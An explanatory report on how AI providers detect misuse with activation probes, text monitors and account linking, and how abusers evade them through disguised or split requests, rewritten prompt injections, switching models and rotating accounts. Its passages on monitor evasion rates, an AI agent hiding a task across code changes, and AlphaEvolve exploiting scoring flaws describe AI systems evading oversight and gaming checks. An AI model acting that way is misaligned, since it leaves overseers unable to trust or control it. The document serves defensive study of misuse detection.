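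The provider also decides how much feedback a running probe gives. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that can run a probe inline or in the background. An inline probe can stop a response almost immediately, though sometimes a few tokens late. A background probe adds no delay but can only flag what it detects. Stopping the response prevents harm but lets the abuser know that something triggered the block. A background flag can stay hidden until the provider acts on it, but by then the abuser already has the answer. Game companies face a similar choice when they delay bans, but a cheater gains only a few more matches from the delay, while an abuser of an AI model may need only one good answer.

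### Does a probe respond to the harm itself?

An abuser can easily replace a suspicious keyword with a synonym. Disguising a request from a probe should be harder, because the model has to infer what the user wants before it can help, and that inference has to be somewhere in its activations. A disguise that completely hid the request from the model would also stop the model from answering it. In this respect, a probe may detect something closer to an intrinsic signal than a keyword filter does.

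The Gemini tests offer some support. Kramár and colleagues applied publicly known disguises to a set of harmful prompts. Their selected probe missed 8.6% of the plain prompts but only 2.4% of the disguised ones, although it was not trained on any such disguises. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about 9% of each. Either the probe detected the harmful requests beneath the disguises, or the disguises looked so strange that they raised the score. In the second case, the probe was relying partly on that strangeness, which a less conspicuous disguise would not have.

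A probe's design matters too. The linear probe that averages all tokens missed 13.7% of the plain prompts and 70.5% of the disguised ones. Both probes had access to the same model's activations, so information in the activations helps only if the probe learns to use it.

Probes can also learn to rely on keywords. When McKenzie and colleagues first had GPT-4o write training examples, particular words too often revealed whether the stakes were high or low. A probe trained on these examples could have learned that "trivial" means low stakes, then failed when someone used the word to play down something serious. They changed how they generated the examples and removed those that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily. Such filtering reduces the problem, but it can't remove shortcuts that nobody thought to look for.

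A more basic limit is that the model needs to understand a task to help with it but doesn't need to recognize that the task is harmful. Deleting a company's billing records takes the same commands whether an administrator is closing an old system or an intruder is destroying evidence. In one test conversation from Alfano and colleagues, a user presented such destruction as routine cleanup. Their probe flagged both the request and the model's action, while a text monitor based on Kimi K3 flagged neither. This is encouraging, but they chose the example to illustrate the probe's strengths.

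Nor can a probe find evidence of intent that the text doesn't contain. Gao makes this point formally. If $O$ is everything the model received and $A = f(O)$ is the activations it computed from that, then once $O$ is known, $A$ adds no information about whether the user means harm ($Y$):

$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$$

A model's activations are computed from the text it processes, so in theory an ideal monitor that read all the text could do at least as well as any probe. Real text monitors are far from ideal, and a probe can still beat them by using what the model has already worked out. But if a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner send identical messages, the activations are identical too. Telling them apart takes evidence from outside the conversation, such as account-level analysis.

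### How probes did against disguised attacks

To test less familiar disguises, Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite harmful requests so that they blended into harmless-looking text. An automated check confirmed that the model's answers were still harmful. The selected probe missed 42.5% of these requests and the linear averaging probe missed 47.6%, so a design that had cut misses on long attacks from 99% to 3% made little difference here. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. Kramár and colleagues write that their "techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks." They also cite earlier research showing that attackers who know a defense can get past most existing safeguards.

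In the same study, a different probe, which used only the highest scores, missed just 3.9% of the rewritten requests. But it also flagged 44% of long ordinary prompts and 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. A provider could not block users based on these flags alone. It might still use a sensitive probe as the first stage of a cascade if it could afford to have a larger model check that much traffic.

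The probe that Alfano and colleagues built did better in a different test, catching many more harmful chunks of AI agent logs than the Kimi K3 text monitor did. It also flagged more of the chunks counted as harmless, 10.8% against 7.2%, so part of its lead came from flagging chunks more readily. Some of these may not have been false alarms, since many that the researchers inspected in harmful logs did seem to contain harmful material.

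For whole logs, the gap in recall almost disappears:

| Measure | Probe | Kimi K3 text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught, 5% setting | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmful logs caught, 5% setting | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmful chunks caught, 1% setting | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmful logs caught, 1% setting | 80.2% | 64.9% |

Each setting is the maximum share of harmless logs that the threshold could flag during calibration. To find bad accounts, a provider only has to catch one chunk per log, and at the looser setting the text monitor does that nearly as well as the probe. The probe helps much more if the provider wants to stop each harmful step as it happens. On single requests outside long conversations, the text monitors did better than the probe when false alarms had to be rare.

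False alarms were less common in ordinary work. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. In a million sessions with 100 abusive ones, that rate would produce about 5,600 false flags and 94 true ones, so roughly one flag in 61 would be right. At the 1% setting, the probe flagged 0.09% of the coding sessions, so about one flag in 12 would be right. That estimate is based on only three false alarms, and people who do legitimate security work would probably trigger more.

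Alfano and colleagues also tested the probe on attacks that had already succeeded. The attacks came from Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan, which had targeted 88 kinds of harmful behavior in Beam and succeeded in 8.27% of attempts. When the researchers replayed the attacks with the probe running, the share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell to 0.56%. Most of the flags came before Beam began its answer, so an inline probe could have prevented much of the harm.

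For every successful attempt that got through, the probe flagged about 14 others. If the attacker lost an account with each flag, attacks could become much more expensive. But an abuser usually needs only one method that works. Shade had at least one unflagged success for 77 of the 88 behaviors before monitoring, and still had one for 16 with the probe running. That is a 79% drop in behaviors, compared with a 93% drop in successful attempts.

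Shade attacked Beam alone, and the researchers added the probe afterwards, so Shade received no feedback from it. The test therefore measures how well a new probe catches attacks designed without it, which is roughly what a provider could expect on the first day. A real attacker who saw some attempts blocked and others succeed could repeat only the ones that worked. Against such an attacker, the 16 open behaviors are more informative than the 0.56%, and even 16 may be too low, because Shade could not look for new attacks on the probe.

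### Keeping a probe up to date

Abusers will find some gaps, so a provider needs to retrain its probes as new cases come in. Average recall depends on how often the provider retrains relative to a probe's half-life, so it helps if probes are easy to retrain, even if each new one works only briefly.

Retraining may not take many examples. McKenzie and colleagues improved a probe trained on artificial conversations by adding as few as 32 examples from the settings where they wanted to use it. The artificial data still helped when they had 256 real examples, so a provider should add new cases to the old data instead of starting again. These examples came from ordinary changes of setting, so 32 may not be enough to catch a deliberate new disguise. Abusers could also switch to another disguise after each update.

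Real examples seem to matter more than artificial ones for finding gaps. At the 1% setting, Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 92.1% of harmful logs from their artificial attacks but only 72.7% from actual use. Its performance was still improving when they reached about a million labeled chunks. The most useful new examples are those the current probe misses, but a cascade doesn't send low-scoring messages to the larger model. A provider has to find these misses some other way, for example by having the larger model check a random sample of messages that passed.

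A provider can easily get somewhat different probes from the same data and design by changing the random seed, which sets the starting point for training. It could keep several good probes and switch between them, so that an abuser who had learned to evade one would face another. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. Compared with a typical seed, this cut the error measure by only 0.003 in the median case, whereas switching from the linear averaging probe to the best design cut it by 0.039. They didn't test switching between seeds to counter evasion. Probes trained on the same data probably miss many of the same cases, so switching seeds is likely to help less than adding new examples would.

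Google DeepMind also searched for better probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve it. The system tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap between an ordinary attention probe and the best performance the researchers thought possible. Automated search could shorten the time between finding a weakness and fixing it, although in early runs on a related task the system sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problem.

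The provider has to set the threshold again after each retraining. Developers often judge probes by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, but a probe with a high AUROC can still perform badly at the chosen threshold. Gao tested a probe for predicting whether an AI agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in the data it read. Its AUROC was 0.92, yet at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases where the agent followed the instructions. Other monitors in the same test, with thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, produced 18.7% to 20%.

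Gao also gives a minimum for the number of independent harmless cases, $m$, that a provider needs before it can be 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms below a share $\alpha$:

$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

A 5% limit requires 59 harmless cases, a 1% limit requires 299, and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. A large provider has enough harmless traffic to meet this requirement easily. But the cases must resemble current use, and a threshold that passes may still miss most abuse.

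Even if abusers do nothing, a provider can make its own probe unreliable by changing the model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested unchanged probes on updated models. Most probes still worked after quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, often made them unreliable. Probes for private personal information degraded most, while probes for whether a model would refuse a request were fairly stable. Duan recommends rechecking probes after any fine-tuning and, where necessary, realigning them with the new activations, which doesn't require new labels.

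A completely new model needs a new probe, because the same position in its activation vectors no longer means what it did in the old model. This also makes leaked weights from the old probe much less useful. But disguises that fooled the old probe may still work if the provider trains the new one on the same examples. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) explores monitors that can move between models because they describe activations relative to a set of reference examples, called anchors. Such monitors would save providers work, but what an abuser had learned about one might also carry over to the next model.

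None of the experiments by McKenzie, Kramár, Alfano or Duan and their colleagues followed a deployed probe while abusers adapted to it, so they don't give a half-life for a probe's effectiveness. Duan's results concern changes in the model, and the attack tests each used a fixed collection of attacks. A provider could estimate the half-life by keeping an old probe and the model it was trained on, then running both on misuse that investigators confirmed in later months. The investigators would have to find those cases without the probe's help, because otherwise the sample would leave out abuse the probe had stopped catching.

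## How have abusers responded to usage monitoring of AI models?

According to AI companies' own reports, some abusers reworded requests after a refusal, some replaced accounts after a ban, and some took the refused work to another model. No documented case clearly shows an abuser reacting to a published signal. A probe scores the text of one conversation, so it can't detect whether the same person sent a related request in another conversation or from another account. To catch misuse spread across conversations or accounts, providers also have to monitor accounts and patterns of use.

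### Looking beyond a single message

One way to monitor usage is to link accounts that belong to the same operation. In the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026, DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Anthropic suspected that DeepSeek was spreading the load to get more traffic through and avoid detection, but the coordination also made the accounts easier to link. Moonshot mixed several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognize as a single operation.

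Accounts can be linked without anyone reading conversations, but the links can reveal who runs the accounts. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. Linking can also connect strangers, such as students who share a university network or colleagues who share a company card. A provider with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs of accounts, so a rule that wrongly linked one pair in a billion would create about 500 false links.

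Even when monitoring correctly links accounts to each other, some of their users may have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a group of Russian freelancers building software for attack drones. Eight of the group's nine accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work. Stolen credentials cause a worse problem. One hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that programs use to access a model, and mixed the malicious requests with those of the keys' owners. Monitoring based only on the account would have cast suspicion on the victims.

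Summarizing conversations in layers can reveal patterns that nobody knew to look for. A model writes a short summary of each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model then describes each group. Investigators can start with the broadest descriptions and open only the groups that look suspicious. Clio, which Anthropic researchers presented in 2024, groups conversations to find coordinated abuse, among other things. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) points out that Clio's developers published no measurements of how well it finds such abuse.

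Such grouping could catch an operation that keeps changing accounts. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, but the scripted requests were always for 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic doesn't say that clustering found this operation, but it now looks for the operation's habits as well as its accounts.

With layered summaries, people read fewer raw conversations, but software still has to process all of them, and a summary can contain private details. A group of similar conversations is also weak evidence of abuse. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

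A monitor can also carry evidence over from one request to the next, but this takes storage and computation. If it rereads the whole conversation after each of 70 messages, it reads 2,485 messages instead of 70, unless it can reuse earlier work. Carrying evidence over also conflicts with some services' promise to store no customer data. Many businesses have good reasons to want that promise, but one platform for biologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude used a service that made it to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic concluded that offering advanced biology capabilities safely would require some data retention, along with evidence about accounts and institutions.

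Identity checks make replacement accounts more expensive. When Anthropic sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can ask users to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. Honest users who are flagged also have to hand over personal documents, and some will fail or refuse. Abusers can also get past identity checks. One criminal group that Anthropic investigated automated passing identity checks on exchanges and marketplaces and built up a stock of verified accounts. It also tricked victims into completing real checks, then took over the verified sessions. The market in fake Twitter accounts suggests that other abusers would soon be able to buy verified accounts.

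Human investigators can combine all this evidence, but they also see the most private material. For example, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, so Anthropic's investigators saw the work of people who didn't know they were using Claude. One was an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company whose requests contained internal code and working passwords.

### Harm spread over innocuous requests

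Brown and colleagues cite an OpenAI report from February 2025 about people who used its models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. A single request for help with a cover letter or an interview question looks innocent, and the fraud becomes visible only when someone looks at many of them together.

To measure the problem, Brown and colleagues built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a set of harmful biology and cybersecurity questions. They wanted questions that strong models could answer but refused to, and that weaker models without safeguards couldn't answer. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50 on biology and some on cybersecurity. The simulated attacker used a weak model to split each question into harmless-looking parts, sent the parts to a strong model, and used the weak model to combine the answers.

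They defined misuse uplift as the extra success that the strong model gives the attacker:

$$\Delta = r_{\text{attack}} - r_{\text{weak}}$$

Here $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of harmful questions the attacker answers correctly with the strong model's help, and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share the weak model answers correctly alone. The table shows the share of biology questions answered correctly with four of the strong models. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to overcome a model's refusal.

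| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak tested | Question split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 71% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |

Splitting the question helped most against GPT-5, which refused nearly every direct question and resisted the jailbreaks but answered 48% of the parts. The questions were multiple choice, so some correct answers were lucky guesses. The uplift is also large partly because Brown and colleagues kept only questions that the weak models usually got wrong.

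Parts of harmful questions were harder to detect than jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a freely available text classifier, ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 71% of the time for jailbreaks and 60% of the time for parts of questions, compared with 50% for guessing. After training on examples of the same attacks, it reached 89% for jailbreaks and 76% for parts of questions.

Brown and colleagues then tried to detect harmful users instead of harmful prompts. A monitor that checked only a user's latest requests failed when the attacker sent enough innocent ones between harmful ones. They therefore used the trained Llama Guard to score every prompt and kept each user's 30 most suspicious ones, however old. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, assessed the user from those 30 prompts together. This raised its ranking score to 86%, from 71% when it assessed single prompts.

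Harmless requests could still hide the harmful ones. Suppose a user has sent 400 prompts, 20 of them harmful. If the scoring model ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one 76% of the time, a harmful prompt will on average rank below 24% of the 380 harmless prompts, or about 91. Many of the harmful prompts will therefore miss the top 30. In the experiment, diluting harmful prompts in this way significantly increased false positives for every monitor.

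The test was harder than real monitoring in that its harmless prompts covered similar biology and cybersecurity topics, while most real users ask about other things. But it was easier in that every prompt from an attacker carried the same user label. If a provider investigates any account with at least ten suspicious requests, it will catch an abuser who sends 60 from one account but miss one who sends six from each of ten accounts, unless it links the accounts. Brown and colleagues argue that opening and switching accounts costs money and can itself look unusual.

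### Rewriting recorded attacks

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* also found that monitors do better when they see more than one message. Its roughly 6,200 simulated conversations include harmful tasks that a user split into a median of seven requests. With false positives limited to 10%, a monitor that read one message at a time caught 78% of these tasks, and one that read the whole conversation so far caught 96%. Adding innocent requests between the harmful ones lowered recall by only one to five percentage points. But the benchmark added at most one innocent request in each gap, a much milder dilution than in the tests by Brown and colleagues.

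A 10% limit would allow far too many false flags on real traffic. The monitor that read everything also tended to flag early, often at preparatory steps such as looking up someone's public profile. It first flagged between the model's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal in only 17% of cases. Some monitors judged what the model did instead of what the conversation was about. With most underlying models, they still flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the model refused at the first harmful step.

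The researchers then tested whether an opponent could rewrite recorded attacks to get past a monitor. They took 80 conversations that the monitor had flagged. Half were the split tasks, and half were prompt injections, in which a document or email that the model reads contains an attacker's instructions. A language model rewrote parts of each conversation, with up to five attempts, and learned after each failure where and why the monitor had flagged it. A rewrite counted only if the attack was still harmful.

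| Monitor | Prompt injections that evaded it | Split tasks that evaded it |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the whole conversation | 5 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Judges the model's actions | 2 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Judges actions, with thresholds set for 10% false positives | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

All five evasions came in the first two attempts, so more feedback didn't help. With only 40 conversations, the true evasion rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 27%. That monitor was hard to evade partly because it flagged most conversations, even harmless ones. In the main evaluation, it gave the highest possible suspicion score to 63% of the harmless conversations in the injection test, so it would have flagged at least that many at the threshold used for these 40 conversations.

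The editing opponent was also much weaker than a live one. It could change how an email was worded or how the model described its work, but not what the model had already done. If the monitor flagged the transfer of stolen files, the transfer stayed in the record after every rewrite. The benchmark didn't test what a live abuser could do, such as choose another route, adjust the next request to the model's response, or abandon a suspicious conversation and start again from a new account.

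Studies in which the opponent chooses its own actions have found far more evasion. The paper cites SLEIGHT-Bench, where 20 of 40 attacks got past a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 in all ten trials, with false positives limited to 1%. In another study, an AI agent that spread a hidden task over several code changes evaded detection at least 65% of the time. The opponent in both studies was an AI agent that could plan its actions around the monitor. A human abuser has to get a model to cooperate, so human abusers' success rate probably lies between these figures and those for edited recordings.

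### Refusals, blocks and bans

Anthropic's September report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The clearest reactions in it followed obstacles that the abusers met while using a model or running an attack:

| Abuser | Obstacle | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Russian media operation in the Central African Republic | Refusal to name people as militants | Attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead |
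| Company selling election manipulation in Malaysia | Refusals | Negotiated milder wording |
| User linked to a Chinese police academy | Refusal to write a surveillance report | Asked again and got guidance on controlling ten named citizens |
| Platform for biologists | Blocked requests | Sent them to a rival model |
| Same platform | Ban | Returned within days |
| Alibaba | Ban | Moved to a second pool of accounts |
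| Russian espionage group | Detection by security products | Rebuilt its malware |

An abuser sees a refusal immediately and can reword the request without penalty. A ban comes later and doesn't show which signal led to it, so the natural response is to replace the account. In the Bangladesh case, Anthropic expected the operator to return and set up detection in advance.

Some abusers hid their purpose from the start. An Iranian developer of surveillance malware divided projects into pieces that looked like ordinary web development. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests but was less consistent when the developer spread the work over smaller sessions. This matches what Brown and colleagues found in their tests. The developer may have learned to split up the work from the refusals, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the refusals came first.

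An abuser can make a detection signal useless by sending the requests that would trigger it to another model. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed changing the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists and already had a way to send refused requests to a competitor's model. After the ban, the platform's developer set up the software to send sensitive biology requests to more permissive models and added a test to make sure they never reached Claude.

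A blocked request had started the investigation, so these changes removed the signal that had exposed the platform. The classifier still worked, but fewer dangerous requests reached it. Claude continued to help edit documents from the virus research. The documents now emphasized functions the virus lost instead of those it gained. Anthropic doesn't say whether the researchers chose this wording to avoid the classifier.

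Anthropic's report can't show which response is most common, because providers see only the abusers they catch and Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases. The report leaves out abusers who changed their methods well enough to escape detection, as well as those who gave up after a refusal. Anthropic learned of two of the report's nine influence operations from outside tips, one from OpenAI and one from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization. Its own monitoring had apparently missed both.

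### Did distillers react to publication?

Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in its February post, and all three appear again in the September report, so the publicity evidently didn't stop them. In February, Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek and 3.4 million to Moonshot. It later counted over 12.1 million from DeepSeek in two weeks of July and over 23 million from Moonshot between May and July. The periods differ and Anthropic's detection may have improved, so the figures can't show how much distillation grew.

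Some of the newer methods would have hidden the repetitive, narrowly focused requests that the February post named as a hallmark. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their customers' requests to Claude and collected the answers, while Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations through Claude. Real users ask about many different things, so this traffic looks much less repetitive.

The labs had other reasons to do this. Real conversations make useful training data, and Moonshot and DeepSeek could present Claude's answers to customers as their own. Anthropic doesn't say when the labs began, so they may have started before the February post.

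It is also unclear whether MiniMax was trying to avoid detection when it resold access to American models through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. In February, Anthropic had disclosed that it identified MiniMax through request metadata and infrastructure. A shell company would make such identification harder, but reselling access also let MiniMax collect other people's conversations for training.

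Dividing the traffic by the number of accounts shows why a limit on each account's volume would have caught some campaigns and missed others:

| Campaign | Traffic | Accounts | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million a day | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 in ten days | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 in 20 days | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
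| Moonshot's forwarded requests | Almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | About 6 |

These are averages, and some accounts were probably much busier than others. Still, an ordinary programmer can easily send more than six requests a day. A provider could recognize Moonshot's traffic only by linking the accounts or finding other evidence of where the requests came from.

The distillers' reaction is clearer in the case where Anthropic stopped returning Claude's raw reasoning and sent a coded reference to it instead. Moonshot and DeepSeek found ways to recover the reasoning from those references, and Anthropic began developing new defenses. The distillers didn't need a publication to learn about the change, because they could see that the reasoning was missing.

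Other companies have reported similar efforts. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. These, too, are restrictions that DeepSeek would have run into by using the service. Google also published an account of distillation attacks in 2026.

The most likely examples of abusers reacting to published signals are influence operations that tried to hide their use of AI. The Russian operation in the Central African Republic told Claude to avoid formatting that makes text look machine-written, and a Kenyan operator had it make batches of 50 social media posts sound more human. Public discussion of how to recognize AI writing may well have prompted these instructions. But they were meant to fool readers and social media companies, and Anthropic could see the instructions themselves.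 Instructions to hide AI use can be a signal of misuse, just as splitting cash deposits can be a sign that someone is hiding their size.

### Moving to other models

When an abuser leaves for another provider, the first provider records less misuse, but total harm may not fall. The uplift formula can estimate the benefit of driving the abuser away. Suppose an abuser would succeed at 50% of a set of harmful tasks with a closely monitored model and at 30% with the best unmonitored alternative. Driving the abuser away then lowers their success rate by 20 percentage points. This benefit shrinks as the alternatives improve.

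Some abusers switched to a different model, sometimes from the same company. When Zhipu gave up on distilling Fable's hacking skills, it switched partly to Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, and partly to another American company's leading model. A researcher working on bird flu used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic attributes to the biology classifiers on its stronger models. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical. In this case, the move to weaker models probably reduced the risk.

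It is harder to keep abusers away from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Brown and colleagues note that people can remove these models' safety training with modest further training. They also estimated that open models had historically trailed the leading closed ones by at least six months. For tasks that don't need the latest model, an abuser can run an open model privately and avoid usage monitoring with little loss of capability.

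Abusers can also keep using what a model produced before they were banned. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The system ran on the service's own computers with local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped only further design help. A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons had built simulation software that worked without Claude.

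Abusers can also use several providers at once, leaving each with only part of the evidence. The studio behind the fake dating apps used Claude for conversations, another company's model to suggest replies for paid workers, and a third model for pictures. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed how the studio made money from the deception. Companies can partly make up for this by sharing what they find. OpenAI told Anthropic about the Kenyan operator, who had kept returning to OpenAI's service, and the tip led Anthropic to the operator's Claude account.

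### Does AI help abusers adapt faster?

The strongest evidence that AI can help attackers evade detection faster comes from a Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. People stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. Anthropic warned that skilled attackers might now get around new detections faster than defenders can develop them, "at least in theory". It did not report how long the rebuilds took or give figures for similar groups working without AI.

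Speed matters because defenders also need time to replace a signal that has stopped working. If abusers take $t_a$ days to evade a new signal and the defender then takes $t_d$ days to produce another, the share of the time in which the defender has a working signal is

$$\frac{t_a}{t_a+t_d}$$

If abusers take a week to evade a signal and defenders take a week to replace it, detection works 50% of the time. If AI cuts the abusers' time to one day and defenders still need a week, that share falls to 12.5%. It returns to 50% if defenders also get down to a day. Faster adaptation by abusers therefore reduces detection most where defenders still write, test and approve new signals by hand.

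The espionage group could also test new malware against many security products immediately, because those products run on a customer's own computer. People trying to evade an AI provider usually can't do this. They can't install a copy of Anthropic's account monitoring, for example, so they may have to wait for a ban to learn that they were detected. AI can rewrite a request or a program in minutes, but it doesn't shorten that wait, so it helps abusers more against refusals, which are immediate.

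AI can also help abusers reuse a successful technique against many targets. A Russian-speaking criminal group broke into one AI company's testing system, then used similar techniques against roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, with small changes for each. An influence operation linked to an Iranian opposition group kept instructions for avoiding detection in memory files that its AI agents reused. Once someone updated a file, the agents could follow the new instructions without their operators having to learn them. Commercial cheat sellers already spread fixes to all their customers this way, but AI agents let a small group do the same without a software business.

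Claude wrote much of the code that the biology platform used to keep sensitive requests away from Claude. The developer had described the work as reducing excessive refusals, which many honest developers also want to do.

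## What should a provider disclose, and how can it slow the decay?

Most of the abusers in Anthropic's September report met refusals and bans, and abusers learn something from these even if the company publishes nothing. A provider therefore has to decide how much to reveal when it enforces its rules, as well as what to publish. It can usually be open about its rules, the existence of monitoring and the overall results, but it should be more careful with exact features and thresholds, because abusers gain more from them than almost anyone else does.

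### What disclosure is good for

Some people will leave a service alone if they expect to get caught. Shostack + Friends Blog (2013) suggested that defenders of computer networks deter such people by regularly disclosing attacks they have detected. To limit how much this helps attackers, the defenders would keep a random share of the attacks secret, perhaps 20% to 50%, and publish the rest after a random delay, once they had cleaned up.

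Keeping some detections secret leaves attackers unsure whether they were noticed. Suppose a defender detects 60 of 100 attacks and publishes 42 of them. An attacker whose attack isn't mentioned knows it is one of the other 58. The defender detected 18 of those, so there is a 31% chance that it detected this one. If the defender published all 60, the attacker could be sure of having gone unnoticed. Anthropic's misuse reports have a similar effect. The company picks its most notable cases, so someone running an ordinary scam can't tell from being left out whether the company noticed them.

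Wrongly flagged users need to know what triggered a flag before they can contest it. How much explanations help abusers depends on how often the flags are right. If only one flag in 112 is right, as in the example of a million sessions, explaining every flag would inform one abuser for every 111 innocent users it helped. If human reviewers check flags first and 95% of the resulting bans are correct, explaining the bans would inform 19 abusers for every innocent user. By this count, the case for explaining is strongest for unreviewed automatic flags, though the count understates the risk because one abuser can share an explanation with others.

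Outsiders also need information to judge whether monitoring works and whom it wrongly flags. The law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2019) warn in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that organizations can use the threat of gaming as an excuse to cut corners, cover up bias or avoid accountability. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) raises the same suspicion about appeals to trade secrets. An AI company that refuses to discuss its monitoring may be protecting a good detector or hiding a bad one, and its customers can't tell which. When the US government wanted to keep reports of telephone and data network failures secret, the security expert Schneier (2004) wrote in *The Non-Security of Secrecy* that secrecy usually adds only "a false sense of security".

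Publishing signals can also help other defenders. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 observable traces that might reveal an AI system operating outside human control, so that people outside governments and AI companies can look for them. It rates one trace, nonstop activity at an inhuman pace, as having little value because it is "easily mimicked". A provider can get some of this benefit by sharing signals privately, as OpenAI did when it told Anthropic about the Kenyan influence operator. But private sharing leaves out small companies and independent researchers whom nobody thought to include.

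### What secrecy is good for

Honest users can follow a provider's rules without knowing how it detects violations, but abusers can use that knowledge to avoid detection. The legal scholar William Stuntz, whom Cofone and Strandburg quote, thought it "deeply crazy" to debate law-enforcement tactics in public while terrorists listen and plan their next moves. Even Reddit, which once published most of its source code, kept secret the part that protected its voting system from spambots.

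The Kenyan phone experiment found that revealing a rule raised its error by 13% to 23%. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared software flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way, and also found harm from full disclosure, which sped up attacks. The comparison with detection signals isn't exact, because a software company can permanently patch a published flaw and publication gives it a reason to hurry, while a provider usually has to replace a published signal. In a theoretical model in *AI in Action* (Waizmann, 2025), firms also do better when consumers can't see what an algorithm takes into account, although "better" here means higher profits.

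Secrecy is also easier to reverse than disclosure, because a provider can't take back a signal it has published. A provider that isn't sure how much a disclosure would help abusers can release a little at a time and check whether recall falls.

### Does a detector have a key?

Computer security experts often object to secrecy by citing a principle from cryptography. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about the system except the key, a short secret that its users can easily change. Modern encryption follows this principle, and its standard methods are public.

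A key protects a cipher because its owner picks it at random from an enormous number of possibilities, and a wrong guess reveals nothing about the right one. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Someone who tried a trillion a second would need about five billion billion years, on average, to find it.

A provider can publish a detector's design and keep its weights and thresholds secret, but this offers much less protection than keeping a cryptographic key secret. Developers train the detector on examples of abuse, so someone with similar examples may be able to train a rough copy. An abuser also needs only a message that passes, not the weights themselves. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers usually found such a message by trial and error, because they could learn from each attempt. Replacing the weights also helps less than replacing a key, because a new detector trained on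 the same data will probably miss many of the same cases.

Random choices are much more like a key. If a provider picks 2% of sessions at random for closer review, abusers can know the method and the percentage without knowing which sessions will be picked. The provider can easily make a fresh choice every day. Decoys such as Valve's Dota 2 trap also resemble keys, because the company can put new ones elsewhere after each use.

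Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore good design advice. A provider should assume that abusers will eventually learn how its monitoring works, and should rely where possible on random secrets that are easy to replace. But the principle doesn't imply that publishing everything else is harmless, because most of what makes a detector work can't be turned into such a secret.

### When does openness improve security?

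Computer experts like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while an American slogan from the Second World War warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, reconciled the two by asking how much a disclosure helps each side:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
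| Helps attackers a lot | Military secrecy | Information sharing |

Publishing software code can help defenders a lot because outside programmers find and fix flaws, while publishing the location of a booby trap mostly helps the enemy. Information sharing is harder to judge because defenders need to warn each other, but attackers could use the same warnings. Swire concluded that disclosure helps most when many outsiders depend on a defense and nobody can reach them privately or make them install it.

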